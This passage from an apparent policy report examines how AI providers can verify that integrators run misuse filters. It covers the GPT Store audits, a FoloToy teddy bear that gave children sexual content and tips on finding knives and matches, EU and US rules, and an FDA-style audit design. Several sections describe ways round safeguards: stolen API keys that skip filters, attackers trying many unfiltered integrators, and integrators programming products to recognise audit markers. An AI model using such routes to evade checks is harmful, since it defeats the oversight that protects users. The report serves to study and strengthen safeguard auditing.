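Some builders clearly caused the problem. Several romantic GPTs acted as a partner or advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, which the plain model did not do. Shen and colleagues found that misused GPTs connected to outside services were more likely to answer inappropriate questions than those without tools. For questions about illegal activities, their answer rate was about 23% higher. If the outside service supplies the content, the model's refusals may offer less protection.

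Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on model fees to write the requests and grade the answers for all 782 GPTs, or a little over a cent each. Getting access was harder because OpenAI offered no API for custom GPTs. The researchers instead automated the ordinary website, which they acknowledged was against OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could run the same audit without that obstacle.

### How few AI toys anyone has tested

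AI toys can expose children to a model that its provider did not intend for them. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. Yet in 2025 the US consumer group PIRG tested four AI toys marketed for ages 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reports tests of three toys using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The testers judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children. That figure depends on what the testers asked, so children would not necessarily get inappropriate answers at the same rate.

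Both groups tested the Miko 3 robot, so they examined six different products in total. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), though some may be duplicates or irrelevant. Six toys that were not chosen at random cannot show how often AI toys fail.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

The best-documented failure involved Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Buyers could choose which AI model powered the bear, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

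PIRG's researchers found that the bear gave unsafe answers with more than one model. According to ABC Tech's *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* (2025), when the bear used a Mistral model, it gave tips on where to find knives, pills and matches and described how to light a match. With GPT-4o, it explained adult sexual content in detail. AFP reported that the researchers had brought up "kink" themselves, but that the bear then asked about the user's sexual preferences. A young child is less likely to bring up kink than to ask about matches. In other conversations, some as long as an hour, the bear discussed even more graphic sexual topics.

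After PIRG published its findings in November 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

Sales resumed before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had "strengthened and upgraded" its content moderation and child-safety safeguards, as Futurism's *Bear Market* reported. PIRG retested the bear and found that it had improved.

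It is unclear which model the bear used after that. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website, which suggests OpenAI had restored access. But AFP, citing FoloToy's site, reported that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, ByteDance's platform. Both could be true, since the buyer chooses the model. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered Futurism's questions.

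PIRG found the problem by talking to the toy. OpenAI could see the requests that reached GPT-4o, but it is unclear from public accounts whether it had noticed anything through its monitoring before PIRG's report. It would not have seen any of the conversations that went to Mistral's model. A tester who has the toy can try every model it offers, whichever company runs it.

The suspension probably put pressure on FoloToy, but so did bad publicity. Suspension is a limited long-term safeguard, because a company that already offers several providers' models can lose one and keep selling. Several providers would have to act to keep an unsafe toy off the market this way.

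Nobody outside FoloToy can say why the bear's safeguards failed. The company's promise to strengthen its moderation implies that it already had some, but that moderation may have been switched off, set too loosely or unable to detect the harmful answers. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's tests, said in a statement published by Fairplay that the public has "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys or what guardrails they use.

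PIRG later tested how providers screen new integrators. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether they were building a product for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reported that PIRG still built a chatbot that acted like a children's teddy bear on the platforms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

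This is good evidence that the companies did little to screen PIRG at sign-up, and that asking applicants a question does not necessarily stop them. It does not show whether a provider would have detected the product once it was on sale and real children were generating traffic.

### Stolen and resold access

People can also reach a model without using an integrator's application. An API key works like a password, so anyone who steals one can send requests directly to the provider. Those requests skip the integrator's filter, age check and user logs, and they look to the provider like the integrator's own traffic. Resellers instead open or acquire accounts and sell access to them, possibly to people the provider has banned.

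The provider's own safeguards, including the refusals trained into the model, still apply when someone gets access through a stolen key or a reseller. But a ban may affect the wrong party. Suspending a stolen key cuts off the integrator it belongs to, and suspending a reseller's account leaves its customers free to buy access elsewhere.

Stolen and resold access can also make coverage figures misleading. Even if 90% of a provider's API traffic passes through applications with a filter, attackers who buy resold access may send all their requests through the unfiltered 10%.

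### Removals and suspensions without a denominator

Shen and colleagues, who audited the GPT Store, provide the most detailed figures on enforcement. They reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later. Five builders put up new versions after OpenAI removed the originals.

Rodriguez and colleagues had much less success. OpenAI answered their email after five days and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which was impractical for so many. Over the next two weeks, seven of the GPTs they had reported disappeared. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues reported GPTs whose violations were visible in the store, while many of those Rodriguez and colleagues reported broke rules only when someone asked them to. Still, the difference shows that the number of removals is a poor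 guide to the number of violations.

These researchers could count removals because the store is public. Outsiders have no comparable list of the applications that use a provider's API. They learned of FoloToy's suspension because OpenAI confirmed it, but neither company disclosed the terms or said when the suspension ended.

No provider appears to publish a regular count of the integrators it has warned, suspended and reinstated. Such a count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many integrators were active and how many the provider had checked. A rise in suspensions could mean that integrators were behaving worse or that the provider was checking them more closely.

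The number of significant violations by AI integrators is not public, nor is the number of integrators who have lost access. The reports on insect-resistant corn, despite their flaws, included both numbers for farmers.

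## What laws, guidance and contracts ask of integrators

Seed companies counted the farmers who broke the refuge rules because EPA required the companies to measure compliance. AI providers have no comparable general duty. European law requires them to give integrators information, and sometimes technical help, but mostly lets providers decide whether to find out what integrators do next. US federal guidance covers misuse through other companies' applications in more detail, but it is voluntary and still a draft.

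### What EU law makes providers tell integrators

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for the AI systems that companies build with them. It calls an integrator a "downstream provider."

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, license, number of parameters, input and output formats, integration instructions and some information about the training data.

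The minimum list of information that integrators are entitled to does not mention safeguards. It includes the model's number of parameters, but not how often the provider's filter misses dangerous requests or how system prompts change the model's refusals. The broader requirement to explain the model's limitations may cover some of this, since a weak safeguard is arguably a limitation. But a provider that does not want to share its test results can argue that the list does not require it to.

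Article 53 also does not require the provider to check whether an integrator follows the acceptable use policy, or the integrator to report back. US bank regulators, by contrast, expect a bank to negotiate audit rights before it takes on a partner. Providers that release a model's weights and documentation under a free and open-source license do not have to give integrators the documentation Article 53 otherwise requires, unless the model poses "systemic risk," a category for the most advanced models.

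An integrator that gets too little information from a model provider can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on July 31, explains how to report a provider that has broken the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints, which may discourage small companies that depend on the provider they would be accusing. The Commission's power to enforce these rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, was due to begin on August 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

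Some integrators also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann treats companies that fine-tune models as a separate group from integrators, though one company can be both. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all the duties of a model provider. This is reasonable for a shop that adjusts a chatbot's tone, but an integrator whose extra training weakens the model's refusals may also have no duty under the model rules to test them again.

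### Stricter duties for high-risk applications

The AI Act imposes much stricter requirements on "high-risk" applications, a legal category that includes screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out who is responsible when several companies are involved.

Suppose a recruitment firm takes a general-purpose chatbot and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants. The firm has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the system complies. The chatbot's original maker must cooperate. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 spell out what this includes, where relevant:

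- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These items would help an integrator test a safeguard much more than the minimum in Annex XII would. But the original maker can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

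A separate paragraph requires companies that supply a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers cannot avoid this duty in that way, although the paragraph exempts tools and components (but not general-purpose models) released to the public under a free and open-source license. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

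The law does not specify what information the parties must exchange. Schnurr (2026) argued in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that this leaves room for different arrangements but could also make suppliers reluctant to serve high-risk applications. The paper is part of a Centre on Regulation in Europe series that had support or input from the centre's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large suppliers have an interest in narrow duties, but the paper's examples show a real practical problem.

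In one case, an integrator gets a model through a cloud company and has a contract with that company, but perhaps none with the model's developer, which knows most about the safeguards. In another, an AI agent calls a search engine or other web service. The web service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and Schnurr doubted that the integrator could easily get a written agreement from it. A rule that relies on agreements between companies that deal directly with each other works less well when the relevant information is two or three companies away.

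Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027, as the new start date for duties on the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

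The larger limitation for misuse is that the high-risk category depends mainly on what an application is for. A general writing assistant would normally fall outside that category, even though a fraudster could use it to write phishing emails.

Supervision can also be split between regulators. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office exclusive power over certain systems, including those whose model and application come from the same company or group. When a separate integrator builds the application, the AI Office supervises the model's provider but might not supervise the application. If it doesn't, no single regulator automatically sees both a safeguard's design and how the integrator runs it.

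### What the EU code of practice adds

Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another way.

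Independent experts drafted the code. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, recognized that the chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems. They still asked providers to consider the software into which others may foreseeably build a model, because it can affect how well safeguards work. These are the main commitments that bear on integrators:

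| Subject | What signatories agree to do | What they need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Monitor the model inside the signatory's own products | Monitor it inside each integrator's product |
| Knowledge of applications | Describe how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware" | Find out about applications they don't know of |
| Serious incidents | Tell integrators and users how to report them | Require integrators to report |
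| Outside evaluation | Give independent evaluators free access to the model | Arrange access to integrators' applications |

Signatories to the code must gather information about a model's effects after release. The code suggests methods that could cover integrators' products, including collecting feedback from end users, analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Signatories must consider such methods but don't have to use every one.

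The code also lists "offering tools for other actors" as a possible safeguard, and an optional filter would be such a tool. The code does not require the provider to count how many integrators use the tool.

Another provision could change this, because it requires a signatory to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to leave a safety margin. The margin must account for the possibility that people will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. An integrator that switches off a filter has deactivated a safeguard, so a provider that relies on the filter should allow for this in its margin.

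The provider must then justify its decision in a report to the AI Office. In the report, it must explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into AI systems, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If those uses change enough to undermine the justification, the provider must update the report.

Together, these provisions give the AI Office good grounds to ask how much of the claimed protection depends on integrators. But a provider could answer with an estimate, because the code does not specifically require it to measure coverage or fidelity. The public may not see the answer, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

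Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence. A signatory must investigate what caused a serious incident, including any failure or circumvention of safeguards. It has two days to make an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The deadline runs from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement. If an integrator discovers a serious cybersecurity breach on March 1 and tells the provider on March 20, the provider's first report is due on March 25, more than three weeks after the discovery. If the integrator never tells anyone, the provider may never have to report. Providers of high-risk systems have separate reporting duties under the AI Act, but many integrators will not be among them.

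Samwald and colleagues noted that the relevant information is often scattered and may disappear before the provider hears about an incident, so they concluded that providers should keep records in advance. But when an integrator runs a safeguard, the most useful records are usually on the integrator's computers, and the code does not bind the integrator.

### The US draft guidance on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives more direct advice about the whole chain. The AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote this voluntary guidance for models that could seriously threaten public safety. NIST published the second draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the guidance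 as a draft.

NIST's draft is mainly for companies that develop models, but it also gives integrators a role. They can start with the developer's information about misuse, then consider the risks of their own application. NIST directs them especially to its advice on adding safeguards before release and monitoring for misuse afterward. App stores can set terms of service, add their own safeguards to models that people can use directly, and report evidence of misuse.

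For developers, the draft recommends several steps that would help with safeguards run by integrators:

- Test the model with and without safeguards, and after integration into an application.
- Obtain evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.
- Tell integrators what steps they should take to manage misuse.
- Ask distribution channels to monitor for misuse and share information about that monitoring.
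- Publish details of how safeguards apply across different distribution channels.

NIST's definition of a distribution channel covers a cloud company's API, a site where people download weights, and another company's modified version of the model. In the draft, NIST suggests that the developer document how it monitors each channel for misuse and how it determines whether the monitoring works. A developer that followed this advice would have to explain how it checks an outside channel, where it depends on someone else's report.

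The draft only suggests that developers request monitoring, so a channel can refuse. A developer can leave out this documentation without breaking a rule, as with the items that appeared only in FDA's assessment plans. NIST also acknowledged that there were few ways to evaluate whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

### Where US state laws stop

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models. As enacted, it requires all of these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and the largest to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is also aimed at large developers. A company that only builds an application on someone else's model is not a developer under either law, so neither law requires it to run a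 filter, check users' identities or keep logs.

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, does reach beyond the developer, but for a narrower purpose. Passed in 2024, it requires AI companies to put hidden markers in generated content so that others can identify and trace it. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), a company that licenses its generative AI system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to add the markers. It must revoke the license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed this ability, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

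This law is closer to a REMS than anything in Article 53 is. It specifies a safeguard, requires the licensee to keep it, and requires the original company to act when the licensee doesn't. But the 96 hours begin when the company discovers the problem, and the provisions Henderson and Lemley quoted do not require it to look for one. A company that never checks its licensees might therefore never have to revoke a license. A similar rule for misuse filters would need to require companies to inspect their licensees as well as respond to problems.

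### Whether providers can enforce their terms

A provider's contract can require an integrator to run a safeguard even where the law does not. Providers' terms commonly prohibit harmful uses, and companies cite these terms in policy debates as a form of protection. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the effects of openly released models on rights and safety, Meta pointed to its developer guides and its acceptable use policy for Llama 2.

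Henderson and Lemley doubted that courts would enforce many of these terms. They found that model developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms. For example, the licenses for the image generator Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people made such images anyway. No developer sued them, but the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way.

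Cost alone does not explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley saw a deeper problem in the law:

1. A license normally depends on owning something, such as a copyright. Model weights and the text or images a model generates are probably not eligible for copyright in most cases.
2. A company could try to enforce the terms as an ordinary contract instead. But some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright law leaves free to copy.
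3. Laws against computer fraud and against breaking digital locks offer only limited help.
4. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who finds a model's output online has made no promise to the provider.

These objections are strongest against rules on copying a model or using its output to train a competitor. A promise to run a filter, keep logs or allow an audit has little to do with copying, and an integrator with a paid API account has dealt directly with the provider. A court would probably enforce such a promise more readily than a general ban on harmful use attached to a free download, but no case has tested this yet.

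A provider can close an account without going to court. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear without suing it, which fits the pattern that Henderson and Lemley described. But if an integrator refuses to hand over its logs, suspending it won't show whether the filter was running. To find that out, the provider needs an audit right it can enforce, or it has to collect the information itself while the account is open.

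Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Henderson and Lemley warned that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and one team had to break OpenAI's terms to audit the GPT Store. NIST recommends that developers promise not to sue safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow a published policy for disclosing flaws. A provider could extend that promise to tests of integrators' applications on its platform, but could not make it on the integrators' behalf.

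Henderson and Lemley concluded that legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to restrict. They accepted that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent misuse. Their argument is persuasive for broad moral rules, which a company could write to suit itself, but less so for a specific safety task, such as keeping a filter on, because a provider can describe the task precisely and may be the only party able to check it.

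### Why downloaded weights are different

A provider can shut off API access even if its contract would fail in court, but a downloaded copy of the weights keeps working. NIST warned that once weights are widely available, there are very few ways to withdraw a model or prevent people from sharing and modifying it.

To comply with California's 96-hour rule, a provider can revoke an integrator's API license by disabling a key, which ends access within minutes. But revoking a license for weights changes nothing on the integrator's computer, so the provider must hope that the integrator obeys, or persuade a court to enforce a license that may have no copyright behind it. The law also separately requires the licensee to stop using the system, which helps because the duty then comes from the statute as well as the contract.

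Under the EU rules, an open model with systemic risk loses the exemption from Article 53, so its provider must document it for integrators. The code of practice asks signatories to choose safeguards that suit how they release a model and that withstand attempts to remove them by further training. These duties apply mainly to what the provider does before and at release, and they give it no way to see whether an integrator later removes a safeguard.

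NIST suggests releasing powerful models in stages, perhaps through an API first, so that the developer can observe misuse before making the weights public. Once the weights are public, it recommends that the developer give people a way to report misuse, and that the developer cooperate with the sites that host models so that those sites can deal with versions intended for harm. A site can remove a dangerous version, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

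### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Some providers restrict their most dangerous capabilities to approved users, which is the closest AI counterpart to restricted distribution of a drug. One example is OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting for cybersecurity defenders. The setting's safety depends largely on who is given access.

The code by Samwald and colleagues lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. NIST similarly suggests limiting high-risk capabilities to users who are less likely to misuse them and to settings that are easier to monitor. Its example is letting cybersecurity professionals fix bugs before a wider release. But the code does not specify what a provider should check about an applicant, how often to check again, or what should lead it to revoke access.

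The code is much more specific about another group with special access, the independent evaluators who test a model after release:

| | Vetted users | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | The provider decides | People who meet criteria that the provider must publish |
| What they get | Access that others lack | Free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| What they must do | The provider decides | Avoid deliberate disruption, misuse of user data and significant risks to public safety, and follow the provider's rules for disclosing flaws |
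| What the public learns | No specific requirement | Evaluators may publish, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days |

(A signatory can skip this evaluator access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The evaluator rules above otherwise apply to models with systemic risk.)

Treating the two groups differently is reasonable because evaluators, unlike a hospital's security team, exist to produce evidence. Publishing every detail of the vetting process would also help impostors. But a provider could publish its general criteria, as the code requires for evaluators, along with the numbers of people who applied, who got access and who later lost it. An attacker would learn little from those totals.

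An approved user can also be a company with thousands of employees or customers. The provider may have checked the company carefully without knowing who is typing. The code leaves the provider to decide whether approval covers one person, one project or everyone to whom the company gives access.

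## How to test a safeguard that integrators carry out

Neither the EU code of practice nor NIST's draft guidance explains how a provider could measure whether thousands of integrators run a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. The FDA has published a method for planning this kind of evaluation, but only for drugs.

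The test design below applies FDA's method to a hypothetical AI provider with 2,000 integrators. US tobacco inspections are a precedent for the audits. Applying these methods to AI is an inference, and the provider's numbers are invented.

### Earlier proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Most proposals to borrow from the FDA focus on its power to keep a product off the market until the maker shows it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and recommended that regulators approve AI models before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urged serious consideration of such approval for the most advanced models.

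In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a possible process for releasing models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The order that President Trump signed in June asked only for voluntary review. It gave the government 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

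In July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) argued that the order might have created one in practice, with obscure standards for deciding which models were too dangerous to release.

Approval before release mainly tests the model, whereas a REMS deals with what other people do with an approved product. The Ada Lovelace Institute came closer than most to addressing this second problem. It also proposed separate approval for applications in high-risk areas, audits throughout the supply chain, and disclosure by integrators of incidents and near misses.

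### FDA's logic model

A logic model is a chart of the steps people should take in a program and the results that should follow. FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) recommends that drug companies draw one up before they start a program. The guidance is nonbinding, and FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

The company starts with the problem and the goal. It then lists the inputs (such as staff and computer systems), the activities that each participant must carry out, and the outputs (counts of the activities completed). It ends with the outcomes (changes in knowledge or behavior) and the impact (the effect on the harm itself).

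FDA also wants the company to choose a key performance indicator in advance, much as researchers choose the main outcome of a clinical trial. The indicator needs a baseline or a threshold for success, which the earlier knowledge surveys lacked.

Robottom and Sammarco (2024), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, a presentation by two FDA staff members, applied the model to an invented Drug X. It treats a rare neurologic condition, but 25% of patients in its trials developed heart valve damage. Regular heart scans can detect the damage early enough to stop the drug, but neurologists don't routinely order them. The same parts can describe a program in which integrators must run a misuse filter and report abuse:

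| Part | Drug X | Invented AI provider (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Neurologists may not monitor patients' hearts | Integrators may not run the filter or report abuse |
| Activities | Doctors assess each patient every six months and submit a form; the company authorizes dispensing | Integrators send every request through the filter, block what it flags and report serious abuse within three days |
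| Outputs | Forms submitted, patients cleared to continue, authorizations denied and why | Filter checks, blocked requests, abuse reports, failed audits and why |
| Key performance indicator | More than 99% of treated patients had scans on schedule | More than 99% of active integrators pass an unannounced test |
| Impact | Valve damage is no more common than in the trials | Fewer people get useful help with serious misuse |

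When testing a safeguard, an AI provider should count every active integrator, including those that don't answer its emails. The indicator for Drug X similarly counts all treated patients, including those whose doctors never sent in a form. The clozapine manufacturers' figures left such patients out, which is one reason those figures looked so good.

FDA advises companies to look at the key indicator and the impact together, because either can mislead. In the AI case, the four combinations would suggest different next steps:

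| | Little misuse seems to get through | Much misuse gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Integrators pass the tests | Check whether the filter deserves the credit | Improve the filter, or look for routes around it |
| Integrators fail the tests | Check whether something else prevents misuse or the count is missing it | Get the filter running before judging how good it is |

### A baseline and a staggered start

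The TIRF program began for nearly all outpatient prescribers at once, which left researchers without a comparison group of doctors. An AI provider could create a comparison group by introducing its requirement to some integrators before others. FDA's guidance does not cover this kind of staged introduction.

For eight weeks before the study, the provider runs a copy of the filter on its API traffic without blocking anything. It counts the flagged requests that the model answered, and reviewers check a random sample for false alarms. The provider uses the same copy for measurement throughout the study, even if it improves the filter that integrators run, so that its definition of misuse stays constant.

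Twenty integrators start the safeguard immediately because they offer security-testing tools that could do unusual damage. The provider randomly divides the other 1,980 into four groups of 495, with large and small integrators spread evenly, and starts one group every two months. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison.

Suppose misuse requests that get an answer fall from 40 to 22 per million requests in the first group, and from 40 to 36 in the waiting groups. Based on the first group alone, the filter would appear to cause a reduction of 18 per million. Since the waiting groups saw a reduction of 4 without the filter, its estimated effect is 14 per million.

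The comparison can be badly wrong if attackers move to the groups still waiting for the filter. Suppose misuse in those three groups instead rises from 40 to 46. The same calculation now gives a reduction of 24. But if the four groups have equal traffic, total misuse has not changed, because the rises of six in the three waiting groups offset the drop of 18 in the group with the filter.

The provider therefore has to track its total as well as the difference between groups. Even the total excludes people who leave for a competitor. FAR.AI warned in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another.

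### Measuring coverage, fidelity and efficacy separately

In this example, the filter runs on the provider's computers, but each integrator's software has to send it the text and act on the result. The provider can therefore compare the number of filter checks with the number of model requests. If an integrator sends a million requests to the model and only 930,000 to the filter, at least 7% of its requests went unchecked.

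These counts don't show whether the integrator blocked what the filter flagged, or whether it sent the filter the user's actual words. Someone has to test the live product to find out.

| Quantity | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of traffic from integrators that have connected the filter | Connecting it does not mean using it every time |
| Fidelity | Share of harmless marker requests that the product blocks | An integrator could program its product to recognize the markers |
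| Efficacy | Share of realistic misuse requests flagged when the filter runs | The result depends on the requests chosen |
| Abuse reporting | Share of staged abuse cases that the integrator reports | Staged cases may be easier to notice than real ones |

A marker is a harmless phrase that the provider has set the filter to block. If the product answers it, either the filter did not run or the integrator ignored the verdict. The tester changes the phrase often so that integrators can't learn it. If a realistic misuse request gets through, the provider can look up whether the filter checked it and what the verdict was. Outsiders could not look this up for the FoloToy bear, so they could not tell why its safeguards failed.

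The tests also have to resemble real misuse. US states send minors into shops to try to buy tobacco. GAO's *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, found that some states used inspectors under 16, although research suggested this could artificially lower the violation rate. The federal agency in charge did not limit inspectors to those aged 16 and 17 because, it responded, they should represent the ages of actual underage buyers.

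Both arguments support using varied testers for AI safeguards. An account that opens with a blatant request for a weapon is like a very young inspector, because almost anyone would refuse either one. Some tests should use older accounts with an ordinary history, and some should build up to the harmful request gradually.

Few abuse reports can mean little abuse or little reporting. Auditors can stage cases of abuse to estimate how much goes unreported. Suppose they stage 100 cases and integrators report 60. If integrators also reported 300 real cases in that period, and report real cases at the same rate as staged ones, there were about 500 real cases (300 ÷ 0.6). The true number is probably higher if real abusers hide better than the auditors do.

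### Drawing a random sample

The tobacco inspections are a useful precedent because they test many small businesses at random and without warning. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration sets the rules in its *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*. Each state needs a list that covers at least 80% of its tobacco outlets, and states that sample from a list must study how complete it is. States must also complete at least 90% of their planned inspections.

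The national violation rate fell from about 40% in fiscal year 1997 to 17.4% in 2001, according to the *FY2005 Synar Annual Report*. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to inspections, which were only part of a wider enforcement effort. GAO also found that some states used incomplete lists, and that the federal government relied on states to validate their own results. States had a reason to report low rates because high ones could cost them federal money.

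An AI provider would have a similar incentive to find few failures, so an outside auditor should draw the sample and keep the original results. The auditor can start from the provider's list of accounts, but one account may serve several products. The auditor can also look for products that advertise the provider's model and check whether they are on the list.

If a share *p* of integrators fails to run the filter, the chance that *n* random audits find no failures is:

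(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate were 5%, 59 audits would all come back clean about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). So 59 clean audits show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the provider needs 299 clean audits, a figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives for industrial testing.

| Random audits, all clean | Supported with 95% confidence |
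|---|---|
| 59 | Fewer than 100 of the 2,000 integrators are failing |
| 299 | Fewer than 20 are failing |
| 901 | Fewer than 5 are failing |

(The last row takes into account that the auditor has tested almost half of all the integrators.)

If the plan allows one failure, the auditor needs 93 audits instead of 59 to support the 5% limit. The auditor has to choose between these plans in advance, because adding audits until the result looks acceptable would make the confidence level wrong.

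Missing results also make the failure rate uncertain. If the auditor selects 300 integrators and can't get into 30 of their products, the failure rate in the sample could be as high as 10% even if the other 270 pass.

All these calculations assume that an audit detects every failure. A filter that breaks only under heavy traffic could pass a test at a quiet time, so auditors should repeat tests at different hours.

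### An attacker who keeps looking

If 5% of integrators fail to run the filter, a user who picks an integrator at random has a 5% chance of picking one without it. An attacker who tries 20 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

| Integrators failing | One try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |

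Trying a product can be cheap. The researchers who tested 782 custom GPTs spent about a cent per GPT on model fees. An attacker who reads about an unprotected product in an online forum needs only one try. But opening 100 accounts takes time, and a provider may notice the pattern if the attacker reuses an email address or payment card.

To keep an attacker who tries 20 integrators to about a 5% chance of finding one that is failing, no more than five of the 2,000 integrators can be failing. It would take about 900 clean audits to support that claim, and the results would go out of date as integrators changed their software. The provider is better off comparing the number of filter checks with the number of model requests for every integrator each day, and using random audits to test whether those figures are accurate.

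### Weighting by traffic and by danger

A simple random sample would probably include few of the largest integrators, so the auditor should sample each size group separately. Suppose the results are:

| Size | Integrators | Share of traffic | Audited | Failed | Estimated total failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 70% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 360 | 25% | 100 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Small | 1,600 | 5% | 160 | 9 | 90 |
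| All | 2,000 | 100% | 300 | 10 | 93.6 |

Ten failures in 300 audits is 3.3%, but that figure gives the large integrators too much weight. Each small integrator in the sample represents ten small integrators, so the nine failures among them imply about 90 overall. The estimated failure rate for all integrators is therefore 4.7% (93.6 ÷ 2,000). SAMHSA requires states to make the same kind of correction.

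The traffic-weighted failure rate, about 0.5%, is the right figure for an ordinary user, who mostly uses large products. The relevant rate is 5.6% for an attacker searching among the small integrators, who would find a gap in 20 tries about 69% of the time. A provider that published only the traffic-weighted figure would make its program look much safer against attackers than it is.

Traffic is also a poor measure of how much damage a failure could do. The 20 integrators with security-testing tools are all small and handle about 0.06% of traffic. They account for about 6% of the total danger if misuse of their products would do 100 times as much damage per request as misuse of other integrators' products, and 38% if it would do 1,000 times as much.

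Nobody knows the right multiplier, and the answer depends heavily on it. It is simpler to audit all 20 and report their results separately.

### Following up on suspicions

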